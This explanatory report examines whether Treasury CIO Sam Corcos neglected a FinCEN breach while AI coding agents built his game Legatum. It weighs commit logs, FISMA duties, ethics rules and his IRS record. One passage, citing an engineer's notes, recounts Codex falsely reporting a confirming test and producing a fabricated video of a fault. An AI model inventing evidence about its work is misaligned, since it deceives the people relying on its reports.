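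No second count of this kind has appeared, but the first total is plausible. GitHub numbers a project's pull requests and issues in a single sequence, and the pull request for Egypt's new unit, from 25 November, is number 142. If the project had merged 114 by 7 p.m. on Tuesday, that leaves 27 earlier numbers for complaints from the public, abandoned proposals and changes merged over the next few hours. GamesRadar+ also wrote of "dozens upon dozens" of updates in a few days.

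Novaknown thought the steady pace fitted Corcos's account. It does, but it would be stronger evidence if anyone outside the Treasury knew how busy he was with the breach. The pace could have held because the game was able to progress without him while he worked on the breach day and night, or because he was less busy than that and gave the game as much attention on Wednesday as he had on Monday.

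Novaknown's count also includes no updates from before the problems at FinCEN began, because banks' batch filing had failed on 18 November, four days before the game's release. The comparison shows only that the public announcement made no visible difference to the project.

The average doesn't establish that updates went in while Corcos was asleep or at work. A breakdown by hour would be more informative. Suppose he merged every change by hand, slept for seven hours on Tuesday night and ignored the game for an eight-hour working day on Wednesday. He would have had about 16.6 hours left to merge 60 changes, or one every 17 minutes, which a person could do with several agents preparing the changes.

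The repository records the time of each merge, so anyone could check for overnight gaps. Merges that continued at the same rate through 4 a.m. on several nights would be good evidence that the project ran unattended. A gap each night would be weaker evidence that it did not, since an owner can switch the agents off before going to bed.

### Changes that Corcos asked for

The change to Egypt's special unit is the clearest evidence against a literal reading of "on their own". The remark Koebler found in the project's records, "I like Chariot archers for egypt", is a player's opinion. Simulated games can show that a faction wins too often or too rarely, but not that one of its units is dull. Egypt also did not obviously need help, since it won far more of those games than Rome did.

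Dellinger also found that, according to the text of pull request 142, Corcos personally approved four design points for the new unit on Wednesday 25 November, the day of the pull request. This suggests that after Corcos complained about the old unit, an agent probably worked out the details of a new one, and he approved them before it went into the game.

If the date in the pull request is right, Corcos approved the design between 7 p.m. on Tuesday and 7:05 a.m. on Wednesday, Washington time. The pull request is dated Wednesday, which in UTC began at 7 p.m. on Tuesday in Washington. Koebler's article, which links to the pull request, appeared at 7:05 a.m. on Wednesday.

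That was outside normal office hours, so the best-documented case of his directing the agents does not show that he worked on the game during the working day. It was also the first night after FinCEN announced the breach, when the Treasury's CIO might have been expected to have more urgent work. He replied to Tabarrok within the same 12 hours. The published accounts do not establish whether he approved the design before or after writing that the computers were working on their own.

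The remark about chariot archers may be older than the approval. An owner can add a complaint to a task list on a Saturday, and an agent may not copy it into a pull request until the following Wednesday, so the pull request would carry the later date. This matters less for Egypt's unit, where approving the four points was itself an act of direction, than for the other updates in which Koebler found Corcos quoted on how he felt about the game. Koebler took those quotations to show that Corcos was "actively involved in its development", which is a fair conclusion about the project as a whole, but they are weaker evidence that he was involved on any particular night.

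Some of the updates without a quotation may also have begun with a request from Corcos, because agents do not always copy the owner's words into the description of a change.

The commit that added Aztec music is weaker evidence of Corcos's own involvement. Koebler dates it to after midnight on Wednesday. It also added music for each era, sea sounds and gunpowder-age battle sounds, with "production value" as the stated aim. The description, as Koebler quotes it, includes no remark from Corcos like the one about Egypt. Corcos may have asked for Aztec music that night, but he may equally have asked for better sound days earlier and left the agents to decide what that involved. His post on X shows that he was awake at 12:17 a.m., but not that he was instructing the agents.

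### Why the log cannot give hours worked

Even a complete list of Corcos's instructions would not show how long he worked. A request to "improve the production value" takes a few seconds to type and could keep several agents busy for hours, producing a dozen changes, while a request to move one button might take as long to type and produce a single change.

Merging a change need not take any of the owner's time. *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, written by an engineer, describes two ways of working. At the engineer's company, an automated process turns customers' support tickets into pull requests, and a person reviews every fix. But the engineer is also fairly comfortable releasing large amounts of unreviewed code if the testing is thorough enough. Sixty merges would involve 60 human decisions under the first method and possibly none under the second. None of the press accounts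 establishes which method Legatum used, or whether Corcos used one for small fixes and the other for new features.

Corcos's name on a change doesn't show that he made it himself, because an agent can work through its owner's GitHub account. When people complained, for example, Claude Code generated the replies posted under his name. Landymore took the replies as a sign that Corcos still had "plenty of time on his hands", while acknowledging that he had automated the task, but the automation makes that inference doubtful. According to Novaknown, the project closed one complaint 14 seconds after someone posted it, which would be very fast for a person who had to notice it, read it and respond.

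Some invented figures show how little the count of 60 reveals:

- If Corcos spent one minute on each change, he spent an hour in total.
- If he spent five minutes on each, he spent five hours.
- If he spent five minutes on one change in ten and left the rest to the agents, he spent half an hour.

The programmer who rebuilt *Robot Battle* with Claude gave more than five instructions for every commit. At that rate, 60 changes would have needed about 330 instructions, which would take five and a half hours at a minute each. Any of these totals would fit into the 31.6 hours that Novaknown covered.

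The log can also leave out work. The way to find out whether a strategy game is fun is to play it, and a full game of Legatum takes hours. An evening of play would leave no commit, though it might take longer than approving 50 changes. Corcos's opinion of Egypt's old unit could have come from an evening like that or from a glance at a list of units.

The written descriptions in the log also need some caution, since agents write many of them. *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes an engineer who asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a fault. Codex named one, reported that a test had confirmed it and produced a convincing video of the fault appearing. The engineer then tried to reproduce the fault by hand and found that Codex had fabricated the whole demonstration. The statement in pull request 142 that the owner approved a chariot archer is probably true, since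 that Codex model was more than a year older than the ones working on Legatum and an agent has no obvious reason to invent such an approval. But the statement comes from the project's own paperwork and is not an independent record of what Corcos did.

Dellinger accepted that Corcos's agents might have been publishing updates without his input, on his own computer and in his own time, while he did his job. But he also thought the four design points showed that Corcos was paying the game some attention. The record suggests that Corcos gave at least some direction on the night of 24–25 November, though this may have taken him only a few minutes.

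### The claim of three days

Catherine Rampell, a host at the news and opinion outlet The Bulwark, gave the best-known estimate of his time. In a post on X that night, which Novaknown reproduces, she wrote that Corcos "appears to have spent the past three days vibecoding" his game rather than dealing with the breach. She also wrote that his "Claude code" was adding theme music as she typed.

The game went public on 22 November, three days before that night, so Rampell's figure matches how long outsiders had been able to see updates arriving. The work itself must have started earlier, since the project had already simulated more than 2,000 full games by the release date. Rampell may therefore have understated how long Corcos had been developing Legatum. She may also have claimed more than anyone could know about how he spent those three days, one of which was a Sunday.

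Her post also conflates what Corcos did with what his software did. A loop that merges changes from Sunday to Tuesday produces three days of updates whether its owner watches it continuously or checks it twice a day. In her remark about the music, Rampell herself describes the AI as doing the work.

Her wording was cautious, but some of the coverage stated her inference as fact. *US Treasury information chief spent three days vibecoding Civilization game clone* (Borja, 2026) did so in its headline by 10 a.m. on Wednesday. The rest of the headline describes an AI agent attending to the project, which doesn't fit well with the claim that Corcos spent the three days on it himself.

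All three days overlapped with the breach if it began when batch filing failed, but only the last few hours did if it began with FinCEN's public notice. Rampell had reason to think that the trouble was older than the notice. Raw Story's *'Absolutely terrifying' mindset running Treasury tech laid bare by massive hack* (2026) reports that bank compliance staff had told her they could not file suspicious activity reports. But on X she put the outage at more than 24 hours, which was correct as a minimum but covers only about one of the three days.

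Nobody has published the date on which Corcos learned of the intrusion, which is the most important date for judging him. If officials discovered it only on 24 November, he could not have neglected a known break-in on Sunday or Monday. Even so, the Treasury bureau's main channel for receiving reports had been failing since the previous Wednesday, and it is also unknown whether anyone had told him about that.

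The most serious part of Rampell's claim, that Corcos neglected the breach for the game, has the least evidence behind it. The repository doesn't record what he was doing for the Treasury. He could have spent all of Tuesday in meetings about FinCEN while the agents worked, or he could have done nothing about the breach. IBTimes UK found no figure for how much official time he spent on the game, and no other source has supplied one.

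Better evidence probably exists. Coding agents can record each session, including the user's messages, as Claude did for *Robot Battle*. If Corcos kept such records for Legatum, they could show how many messages he sent on Tuesday and whether he sent them during working hours. His official calendar might show what else he was doing at those times. Neither the records nor the calendar has been made public.

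## What does a Treasury CIO have to do during a breach, and may he have a side project?

The hours Corcos spent on the game matter most if the breach needed his attention at the time. Federal law makes the CIO responsible for security across the Treasury, but other people do much of the work of handling an intrusion. Federal ethics rules let officials have hobbies but limit when they can pursue them and whose equipment they can use.

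### Who is responsible for security at the Treasury?

The main law is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). The part that assigns duties within an agency, the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, divides them among three officials:

- The head of the agency, who at the Treasury is the secretary, has overall responsibility. Protection must be "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that an intrusion could cause.
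- The CIO receives authority from the secretary to make sure the department complies. He must maintain a security program for the whole department, set its policies, oversee staff with significant security duties and report to the secretary every year on how well the program works.
- The senior information security officer, whom the CIO designates, carries out the CIO's duties under the act. This official must have professional qualifications and must have security as their primary duty.

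The act does not require the CIO to have security qualifications or to make security his main job. CIOs also buy software, run networks and manage budgets, and Corcos was filling three posts at the GSA as well. During a breach, the security officer would probably direct the work from hour to hour while the CIO supervised.

In June 2026 the Treasury Department's leadership page listed Edward Borrego as acting security officer. No published source confirms that he still held the post in November. A job notice for the post, titled *Associate CIO for Cybersecurity*, describes its holder as "fully responsible" for meeting the cybersecurity program's objectives, including making sure that bureaus comply. Corcos would still have to answer for how well he supervised that official and whether the security office had the staff it needed.

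An older section of the U.S. Code with the same title requires the CIO to report directly to the head of the agency. In a crisis, Corcos should therefore be able to take a decision straight to the secretary, although an assistant secretary would normally rank above him. Congress created the forerunner of the CIO's post in 1980 out of concern that agencies were managing information badly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chief Information Officers (CIOs)* (2024).

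The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives agencies more detailed instructions. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025) told agency heads to direct their CIOs and security officers to act on known vulnerabilities and threats. In March 2026, *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (OMB, 2026) aimed to make CIOs more accountable, partly through new reporting requirements for large departments.

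### Who runs FinCEN's own systems?

FinCEN mostly runs its own data systems. Its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027 describes maintaining and protecting Bank Secrecy Act data as part of the bureau's own continuing work. FinCEN's *Capital Investment Plan* shows that in fiscal 2025 it spent $38.3 million on the systems that collect, analyse and share banks' reports, and $19.4 million on its system for company ownership records.

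The bureau had the equivalent of only 259 full-time employees that year and spent $67.8 million on services from outside the government, so contractors probably do much of the technical work.

Under FISMA, the Treasury's CIO directs the bureaus' CIOs in their security duties. Corcos could therefore order a bureau to fix a weakness, but he would not normally supervise the people fixing it.

FinCEN also depends on the wider department. In fiscal 2025 it finished moving its most important applications to a cloud service that meets the government's strictest security standard for unclassified data. It adopted the Treasury's multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. It also transferred $9.5 million to a departmental technology fund, partly to consolidate systems and strengthen cybersecurity. That was about a sixth of what it spent on its two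 main groups of systems.

How directly the breach concerned Corcos's office therefore depends on how the intruder got in, which FinCEN had not disclosed:

- If the intruder used a flaw in FinCEN's filing software, the bureau's staff and contractors would have to explain it first. Corcos might have to explain why the department's security testing had missed it.
- If the Treasury's shared login system accepted a stolen identity, the failure would be much closer to his own office.
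- If the cloud company made the mistake, investigators would also want to know which officials had approved the service and how they monitored it.

Koebler's article called Corcos "the man responsible for protecting" FinCEN. That is a fair summary of a CIO's role, but the secretary above him is also responsible, and FinCEN controls its own systems more directly than he does.

### What happens when staff find an intruder?

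FISMA requires agencies to have procedures for detecting, reporting and responding to security incidents. The steps below often overlap, since staff may have to cut off an intruder before they know what happened.

1. **Detect the intrusion.** Security analysts notice something odd, such as an employee's account copying thousands of files at 3 a.m., and check whether it has an innocent explanation. They rely on logs, the automatic records of activity on a system. Agency security officers must submit plans for using logs in both monitoring and investigations, under a change described in Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The CIO would normally hear about an intrusion after analysts had found good evidence of one.
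2. **Report it.** CISA has long required civilian agencies to report a possible compromise within an hour of identifying it. Technical staff can do this without waiting for the CIO. FISMA also requires agencies to consult law enforcement, their inspector general and their lawyers, as appropriate.
3. **Contain it.** Staff can block an account or disconnect a computer themselves. Shutting down a service that banks across the country use is a decision for senior officials, because they must weigh the risk of further theft against the harm from the outage. FISMA sets no deadline, but requires agencies to reduce the risk before "substantial damage is done".
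4. **Remove the intruder.** Technical staff save copies of the evidence, delete malicious software, replace stolen passwords and close the gap that let the intruder in. The CIO may have to find money or bring in specialists from elsewhere in the department.
5. **Restore the systems.** Staff rebuild and test what they took offline. A senior official must then accept the risk that they have missed something. Restoring a service too soon could let the intruder back in, while waiting another week would leave banks with a larger backlog.
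6. **Notify Congress if the incident is major.** The agency must inform several committees within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident has occurred. The CIO and security officer would normally advise on that judgement, along with the department's lawyers.

A CIO is most useful when the department has to decide whether to shut a service down, when to restore it and how serious the incident is. He does not have to spend the whole night reading logs, but he does need regular briefings, since he cannot make those decisions well if he first hears of a problem when someone asks him to approve a shutdown.

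Approving a game unit in the middle of the night would not prevent Corcos from taking a call about the breach. It would be more serious if FinCEN had needed a decision when he was unavailable, or if he had skipped a briefing, but no published evidence shows that either happened. Published accounts also don't establish whether he took part in FinCEN's decision to take systems offline.

### Was the breach a "major incident"?

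FISMA leaves the definition of a major incident to OMB. Under a December 2021 memo summarised by JD Supra, major incidents include those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy. Agencies had to report a major incident to CISA and OMB within an hour.

An older OMB memo also covered harm to public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. It counted unauthorised access to the personal information of 100,000 or more people as a major incident. OMB has since replaced both memos but kept much the same test. Young's January 2025 guidance appears to have remained current well into 2026, since OMB's list of memoranda up to June shows no newer annual version.

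A breach of FinCEN's main database would almost certainly meet the test, because the bureau received nearly 29 million filings in fiscal 2025 alone. But FinCEN's spokesperson had said there was no evidence of such a breach, so the answer may depend on what was in the systems the intruder did reach. A file with personal details of 150,000 bank customers, for example, would pass the 100,000-person threshold. The Treasury could also decide that the disruption to banks' reporting was harmful enough by itself, though that would be a harder judgement.

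CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* make the affected agency, in this case Treasury, ultimately responsible for deciding whether an incident is major, though it may consult CISA.

The seven days begin when an agency has reasonable grounds to call a breach major, which can be later than the day staff discover the intruder. The OCC reported its email breach as a major incident eight weeks after discovering it. If the Treasury had reasonable grounds to call the FinCEN breach major on 24 November, it had to notify the committees by 1 December. If it was still examining the affected files, the seven days might not have started.

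No published source reports that the Treasury declared the FinCEN breach major. This is only weak evidence that officials considered it minor, because the law requires them to notify congressional committees, not the public.

A declaration would require the Treasury to describe, in its annual report to Congress, how staff detected and handled the incident and whether the affected systems met security requirements at the time. The report must be unclassified, although the department may put some details in a classified annex.

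### What do the ethics rules allow?

The Standards of Ethical Conduct for federal employees (5 CFR part 2635) allow an official to make a computer game, but three sections could affect how he does it.

Section 2635.705 requires employees to use official time "in an honest effort to perform official duties" unless they have permission to do something else. Some presidential appointees have no fixed leave and need only devote a reasonable proportion of their time to official duties, but a deputy assistant secretary would usually fall under the stricter rule. Officials also may not ask subordinates to work on private projects during official time, which would cover a Treasury programmer but not a coding agent. No published evidence suggests that Corcos asked any Treasury staff to work on Legatum.

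Section 2635.704 bars employees from using government property, or allowing others to use it, for unauthorised purposes. The definition of government property includes computing capacity and intangible rights that the government has bought, so it is broad enough to cover an AI subscription.

Section 2635.802 bans outside activities that conflict with an employee's official duties. An activity conflicts if a law or the agency's own rules prohibit it, or if it would force the employee to withdraw from matters central to the job. Building a strategy game about ancient empires is unlikely to meet either condition.

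The Treasury's additional rules also require written approval for outside employment and business activities, even unpaid ones. Legatum is free, so it looks more like a hobby than a business, but an ethics official might want to know whether Corcos plans to make money from the game or from the player records it collects. Nobody has published whether he asked for approval or whether the Treasury thought he needed it.

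His financial disclosure would not settle this. ProPublica's page does not list Legatum among his outside roles, but the form covers positions such as officer, director or employee, so it would not ordinarily include a game someone makes alone as a hobby.

### Applying the rules to Legatum

Suppose first that Corcos gave his agents a list of tasks at home in the evening, using his own computer and an AI account he paid for. He could almost certainly let them work all night and while he attended a Treasury meeting the next morning, because a program running on his home computer uses none of his official time.

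The answer would depend on who owned the computer, who paid for the AI and whether Corcos was on duty when he gave the instructions. Being at home would not mean he was off duty, since an official dealing with an emergency at 11 p.m. is working wherever he is. The game is in his personal GitHub account, but that does not show who provided the computer or the AI, and nobody has published those details.

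If he typed instructions at his desk during the working day, the rule on official time would apply. It does not set a number of minutes for personal matters. In practice, managers tolerate short breaks and the occasional private phone call, and a lunch break is usually the employee's own time. Typing twenty instructions over a ten-hour day, at a minute each, would probably cause little trouble. Spending two hours on the game while colleagues waited for a decision about the breach would be hard to defend.

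An investigator would need the times of his messages to the agents, his work schedule and any record of leave to tell these situations apart. None of these is public. The known times offer little evidence that he broke the rule. 2game.info dates the first public version to about 12:30 a.m. on 23 November in Japan, or 10:30 on Sunday morning in Washington. The best-documented instruction during the breach also came outside normal office hours.

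The property rule would matter most if the Treasury had paid for the AI. Agents working at 3 a.m. would then be using government property, even if Corcos was off duty and asleep. Agencies often allow limited personal use of office equipment when it costs the government almost nothing, such as printing a boarding pass. An AI project that makes dozens of changes a day is harder to fit into that exception, especially if the supplier charges by usage. With a fixed monthly subscription the extra cost might be zero, but he would still need permission to use it for a private game.

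The Treasury might have given him such permission, for example by approving the project as a way to test coding agents. Invoices for the Claude and Codex accounts would show who paid, and any written authorisation would show what the department allowed. Neither has been published, and no public evidence indicates that the Treasury paid for any of Legatum's development.

An official could follow all these rules and still handle a breach badly, for example by ignoring urgent messages from FinCEN after finishing work at 6 p.m. The secretary would have to treat that as a job performance problem. The Treasury's inspector general might also examine the department's response, since FISMA requires an independent evaluation of the department's security program every year.

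## What had Corcos done with Treasury technology before the breach?

When FinCEN announced the breach, Corcos had been CIO for about 18 months, after several months advising the Treasury on technology. Most of the published record of his work concerns the IRS, where he helped stop a large amount of contract work. The IRS technology department then shrank sharply. No published finding links any of his decisions to the FinCEN breach.

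### The IRS contracts

In March 2025 Corcos, then a special adviser, said on Fox News that his team had stopped about $1.5 billion of work on modernising the IRS's computers. Lawder of Reuters wrote that Corcos had found contracts with outside consultants worth tens of billions of dollars, for an effort decades behind schedule. Corcos said most of the cancelled projects were leading the agency into a "death spiral of complexity". In an interview that FedScoop quotes, he complained that the government could not collect taxes "without paying a toll to all these contractors". Fox Business' *DOGE says IRS modernization program is $15B over budget* covered the same case, which he made alongside the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

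The $1.5 billion of cut contracts was a large sum for the IRS. According to FedScoop, the agency had spent roughly $2 billion on 23 modernisation programs in fiscal 2024. But contracts can run for several years, so the cuts did not necessarily remove three-quarters of a year's work.

Corcos did not choose all the contracts that the IRS cancelled that year. *The IRS Cancelled Contracts Potentially Saving Hundreds of Millions of Dollars* (2026), a report by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes a wider review that began in February 2025. The GSA listed contracts to consider ending, the Treasury passed the list to the IRS, and the IRS evaluated it. Published accounts don't establish how many of these contracts were also part of Corcos's $1.5 billion.

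The watchdog's figures therefore cannot confirm or refute his, but they show how hard such savings are to measure. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Contract Purge Threatens Taxpayer Services, Watchdog Says* (2026) put the potential savings at $645 million. Accounting Today's *IRS canceled $225M in taxpayer-facing contracts* reports that TIGTA could estimate savings for only 322 of the 344 cancelled contracts. The other 22 made up 89% of the total value, with potential savings of $11 billion.

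Cancelling a contract can also save much less than the contract's value. If the IRS had already paid $70 million of a $100 million contract for new software, for example, cancelling it would save at most $30 million. It would save less if the agency had to pay someone else to finish the job or keep the old software running.

The main criticism was that the cuts could harm the public. The contracts that the IRS considered cancelling included 146 that involved taxpayer services, such as updates to filing systems, and by July 2025 it had decided to cancel 115 of these. TIGTA warned that this could cause delays and gaps in service, although it did not know how much harm the cancellations had done.

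The Treasury answered that the old approach had failed for decades. Michael Faulkender, then acting IRS commissioner, said the agency had been "five years away" from modernisation for 35 years. Government Executive's *Job cuts could throw a wrench in the IRS's plan to modernize* (June 2025) reported that Treasury leaders promised to finish most of the work within a couple of years. That deadline had not passed when FinCEN announced the breach.

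The new plan included a unified API, a common way for the IRS's separate software programs to exchange data. An employee helping a taxpayer might then see records from several old systems in one place, without the IRS having to replace them all first. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the IRS had not explained its broader strategy or how it would carry out the plan. GAO also told the IRS to consider whether it could still use the work done on the 23 earlier programs.

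Corcos had not ended the IRS's dependence on outside companies. In September 2025 NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, reported new IRS technology agreements with companies including Palantir, for the common API, and Salesforce, for online accounts and contact centers. Hiring them doesn't contradict Corcos's complaint if they charge less or leave the IRS with simpler systems.

### The IRS's technology staff

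The IRS's technology department lost people faster than the agency changed its systems. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) found that 2,497 of the department's employees, or 29%, left between January 2025 and January 2026. The IRS moved another 1,143 to the staff of its chief operating officer. Together these changes cut the department by 42%, which implies it shrank from about 8,600 people to about 5,000.

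Losses were even greater in the senior ranks. TechRadar's *Talk about an unwelcome tax cut* reported that the IRS had lost nearly 80% of its senior technology leadership. About 50 technology executives had left in March 2025, before Corcos became CIO.

Corcos shared responsibility for the reorganisation with officials at the IRS, which has its own CIO, Kaschit Pandya. Pandya wrote to staff about the transfer of 1,000 people in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Shifts 1,000 IT Employees to Chief Operating Division* (2025). The IRS told TIGTA that the restructuring would simplify technical work and align it with the agency's main functions, and that the transfers had nothing to do with performance.

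Accounts differ on why more than 1,300 technology employees took a "skills assessment" beforehand. Managers told them that it would identify their collective strengths and areas for development. TIGTA wrote that it was preparation for the restructuring. IRS officials later said that it was unrelated to the restructuring, that they had used it to check assumptions about whether employees could compete with people in similar private-sector jobs, and that the results had not influenced any decisions.

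*Sam Corcos*, an anonymous online dossier by Ithildin, describes coding tests on HackerRank, a website that employers use to screen programmers, and attributes them to Corcos. Both details are unconfirmed. TIGTA did not call the assessment a coding test or name Corcos in connection with it. Whether it was a coding test matters because such a test, though reasonable for programmers, would be a poor check on people who manage contracts or keep a network running.

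In spring 2025 a Treasury spokesperson defended the wider changes, telling the Washington Examiner that the department was breaking down "data silos" that had hindered the search for waste, fraud and abuse. An employee objected in the same article that tax season was the wrong time for mass changes. A year later Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, told senators that the agency had just completed its most successful filing season and that staff cuts had done no harm. Senate Democrats strongly disputed this, according to FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump*. Before that season, TIGTA had warned of staff shortages and growing backlogs.

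A successful filing season would show that the IRS could still process tax returns. It would be weaker evidence that the agency's systems were secure, because an intruder can read an agency's email without delaying its work on returns.

These losses are also weak evidence about FinCEN, which runs most of its own data systems. *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the whole Treasury had lost nearly 2,200 people in IT management roles since the start of the second Trump administration. TIGTA counted even more people leaving the IRS's technology department alone, although it counted by department rather than job type. Most of the Treasury's technology losses were therefore probably at the IRS. By 6 November, less than three weeks before the breach notice, the Treasury was recruiting IT staff again.

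### Security leaders and earlier hacks

Several of the Treasury's senior technology officials were already leaving before Corcos's appointment became public in May 2025. The table combines the departures reported by FedScoop with those in Heilweil's *Two top tech officials are out at Treasury, sources say*.

| Official | Post | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Arcadi | Treasury CIO | Took the government's resignation offer; Jeff King replaced him in March 2025 |
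| Rajiv Uppal | IRS CIO | Announced his departure in April |
| Brian Peretti | Treasury chief technology officer | Early retirement, reported the week before Corcos's appointment |
| Rick Therrien | Treasury chief information security officer | Retirement, reported the same week |
| Jeff King | Treasury CIO after Arcadi | Departure reported the same week |

Corcos was the third person to hold the CIO post in about five months. Therrien's departure mattered most for security. He had held his post only since July 2024.

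These departures came before Corcos became CIO, but he was already at the Treasury as one of the main DOGE engineers advising it, and Heilweil described tensions there over DOGE's influence. Neither she nor FedScoop reported that he had asked any of the five to leave. He was more clearly responsible for filling the security post, and the Treasury still listed an acting official in it in June 2026, about a year after Therrien's retirement became public.

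Bloomberg published *Trio of Hacks at Treasury Exposes Pattern That Has Banks Nervous* on 30 June 2025, when Corcos had been CIO for less than two months. Bloomberg counted three major hacks at the Treasury in five years, two of which had come to light since December 2024. Those two are presumably the intrusion through BeyondTrust's software and the theft of emails at the OCC. The article also said that departures "pushed by" DOGE had decimated the department's cybersecurity leadership.

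In a broadcast about the review, a Bloomberg reporter said that the Treasury's bureaus handled cybersecurity like separate countries, each with its own budget, staff and executives. Some did it well and others did not. Congress had given the department hundreds of millions of dollars more for security, but some basic protections were missing in all three hacks.

The administration told Bloomberg that it was combining many of these functions to solve the problem. The reporter thought this sounded like the right remedy but said it was not really happening. Many of the senior people who had argued for it had taken the government's buyouts. He said some of them supported what DOGE was trying to do, and that DOGE may not have intended to leave the department without experienced security leaders.

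The Treasury did consolidate some of its technology, and FinCEN adopted the department's multi-factor authentication as part of that work. Congress also approved a Treasury Common Services Center, which by November 2026 provided IT engineering and operations for the whole department. A shared system can give a small bureau better protection than it could afford alone, but a flaw in it can expose every bureau that relies on it. Outsiders don't know how the intruder got into FinCEN, so they cannot say whether consolidation helped, came too late or made things worse.

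Banks had lost confidence in federal regulators' cybersecurity well before the FinCEN breach. On 9 June 2025, financial trade groups told Bessent in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025) that they were "deeply concerned" about how regulators managed cybersecurity risks. They wanted regulators to meet much the same standards they impose on banks. According to Bloomberg, JPMorgan and BNY Mellon had suspended some electronic transmissions of required information. Officials had to visit the banks' headquarters to see it.

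Banks also had a financial reason to raise the issue, because some were using the breaches to argue for fewer reporting requirements. Security experts told Bloomberg that giving regulators less data could make it harder to respond to an attack on the financial system.

Some of the weaknesses predated Corcos. Banking Exchange's *Banking Groups Urge Treasury to Strengthen Cybersecurity* dates the start of the OCC intrusion to May 2023, about two years before he became CIO. Another weakness dates from early 2025, when he was an adviser. GAO found that the bureau that makes the government's payments had put in place only five of 14 controls to ensure that DOGE staff with access to its systems followed its security rules.

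### ChatGPT and Mythos

AI became a larger part of Corcos's record after he became CIO. Under him, the Treasury arranged to buy up to 3,000 ChatGPT licences for at least $1.5 million. By February 2026 ChatGPT had become a department-wide service, according to the Treasury Department's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026). The stated aims were to make staff more productive and to build their familiarity with AI and trust in it. Employees could use it to summarise and analyse all but the most sensitive data.

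The main privacy risk the department identified was that someone might upload restricted information, such as classified documents. The department required users to take a course and accept rules. The service deletes uploaded files after 48 hours and conversations after 30 days, and OpenAI does not train its models on the data. Copies of the conversations go to the Treasury's security operations center.

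Those copies could help the Treasury check whether any of Legatum's art, most of which came from ChatGPT, was made with an official account. Nothing published suggests that it was.

Corcos and the Treasury's chief AI officer, Malik, were both behind the department's AI plans. Malik (2025) wrote in *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* that the Treasury would use AI to translate old code into modern programming languages. He also planned to buy AI coding tools from several suppliers for all the department's software teams. If the tools worked, they could reduce the dependence on contractors that Corcos had complained about at the IRS.

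In April 2026 Corcos wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model then available to only a limited number of institutions, so that his team could use it to search for vulnerabilities. PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic's Mythos*, relying on a Bloomberg report with one unnamed source, said that he hoped to have it within days. The source also said that Corcos had discussed the technology with the Treasury's cybersecurity team the previous week and told staff to prepare for threats from powerful AI.

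Speed mattered because the same ability could help attackers. A model might read a filing website's code and find a form that lets an outsider run commands on the server. Treasury engineers could repair the flaw if they found it first, but an intruder could use it to break in. Anthropic had warned that attackers might use Mythos against companies that did not test their systems and build defences.

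PYMNTS's report shows that Corcos sought access, but not that he received it. Any use in the spring would have been brief. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that by late June export controls had taken Mythos offline and Anthropic was negotiating its return. Meanwhile, an executive order had put the Treasury in charge of a new cybersecurity clearinghouse. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare.

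The episode is some evidence that Corcos did not ignore security, since he saw a new threat and looked for a way to reduce it. It does not show that FinCEN's systems became safer. Even a thorough search of the code would have done little to stop an intruder who logged in with a stolen password.

### Three more jobs at the GSA

In August 2026, Corcos took three acting posts at the GSA in addition to his Treasury job (Will, 2026, *DOGE alum, Treasury CIO Corcos adds three GSA jobs to his portfolio*). A GSA spokesperson told MeriTalk that he had "led complex technology operations" as a CIO and would help make government more effective.

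Corcos's four jobs covered fewer than four separate organisations, though critics can reasonably ask how one person could do them all. Login.gov is part of Technology Transformation Services, so two of the posts put him in charge of a unit and one of its own teams. Thomas Shedd had earlier led that unit while also serving as deputy commissioner, holding both posts for a year, according to GSA's *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*. His successor, Barbaccia, also ran the unit while he was federal CIO.

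Such arrangements were therefore normal in this administration, though not necessarily wise. Corcos took over Login.gov from Greg Hogan, who had been its acting head only since April. In September the White House's budget office ordered agencies across the government to use the service, which gave Corcos a large project outside the Treasury.

He began another reorganisation. On 23 September he emailed several employees of Technology Transformation Services, giving them until that Friday to submit a résumé for "potential reassignment" within the GSA. Will (2026) reported in *Some GSA tech workers may be reassigned, given option to leave agency* that they could instead resign with deferred departure or retire early. Corcos wrote that the effort would help the agency use its existing talent effectively, and a GSA spokesperson said it was meant to support employees and focus their skills on the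 highest priorities.

Employees had until 19 October to decide whether to leave. Those who combined early retirement with deferred resignation could stay until the end of the year, so Corcos's reorganisation at the GSA was still under way during the November breach at FinCEN.

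## What did the critics say, and how did Corcos reply?

Catherine Rampell, the Bulwark host who estimated that Corcos had spent three days on the game, began the public criticism of Legatum while he was still reorganising the GSA's technology staff. Raw Story's *'Should be fired'* (2026) reproduces her post on X, which included screenshots of the game's update log. The post's ID number dates it to 9:37 p.m. Washington time on Tuesday 24 November, the evening of FinCEN's notice. Less than a minute later, she asked in a second post who was paying for the AI.

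The story spread on X overnight. Corcos gave his "on their own" reply at 12:17 a.m., and at 7:01 a.m. the financial journalist Jack Farley joked that people had been promised productivity but never told what type. Koebler's report on 404 Media appeared four minutes later. Tom's Hardware, GamesRadar+ and Gizmodo covered the story later that day. Rampell discussed it again with her colleague Jonathan Last on a Bulwark programme, and Raw Story summarised their discussion on 27 November.

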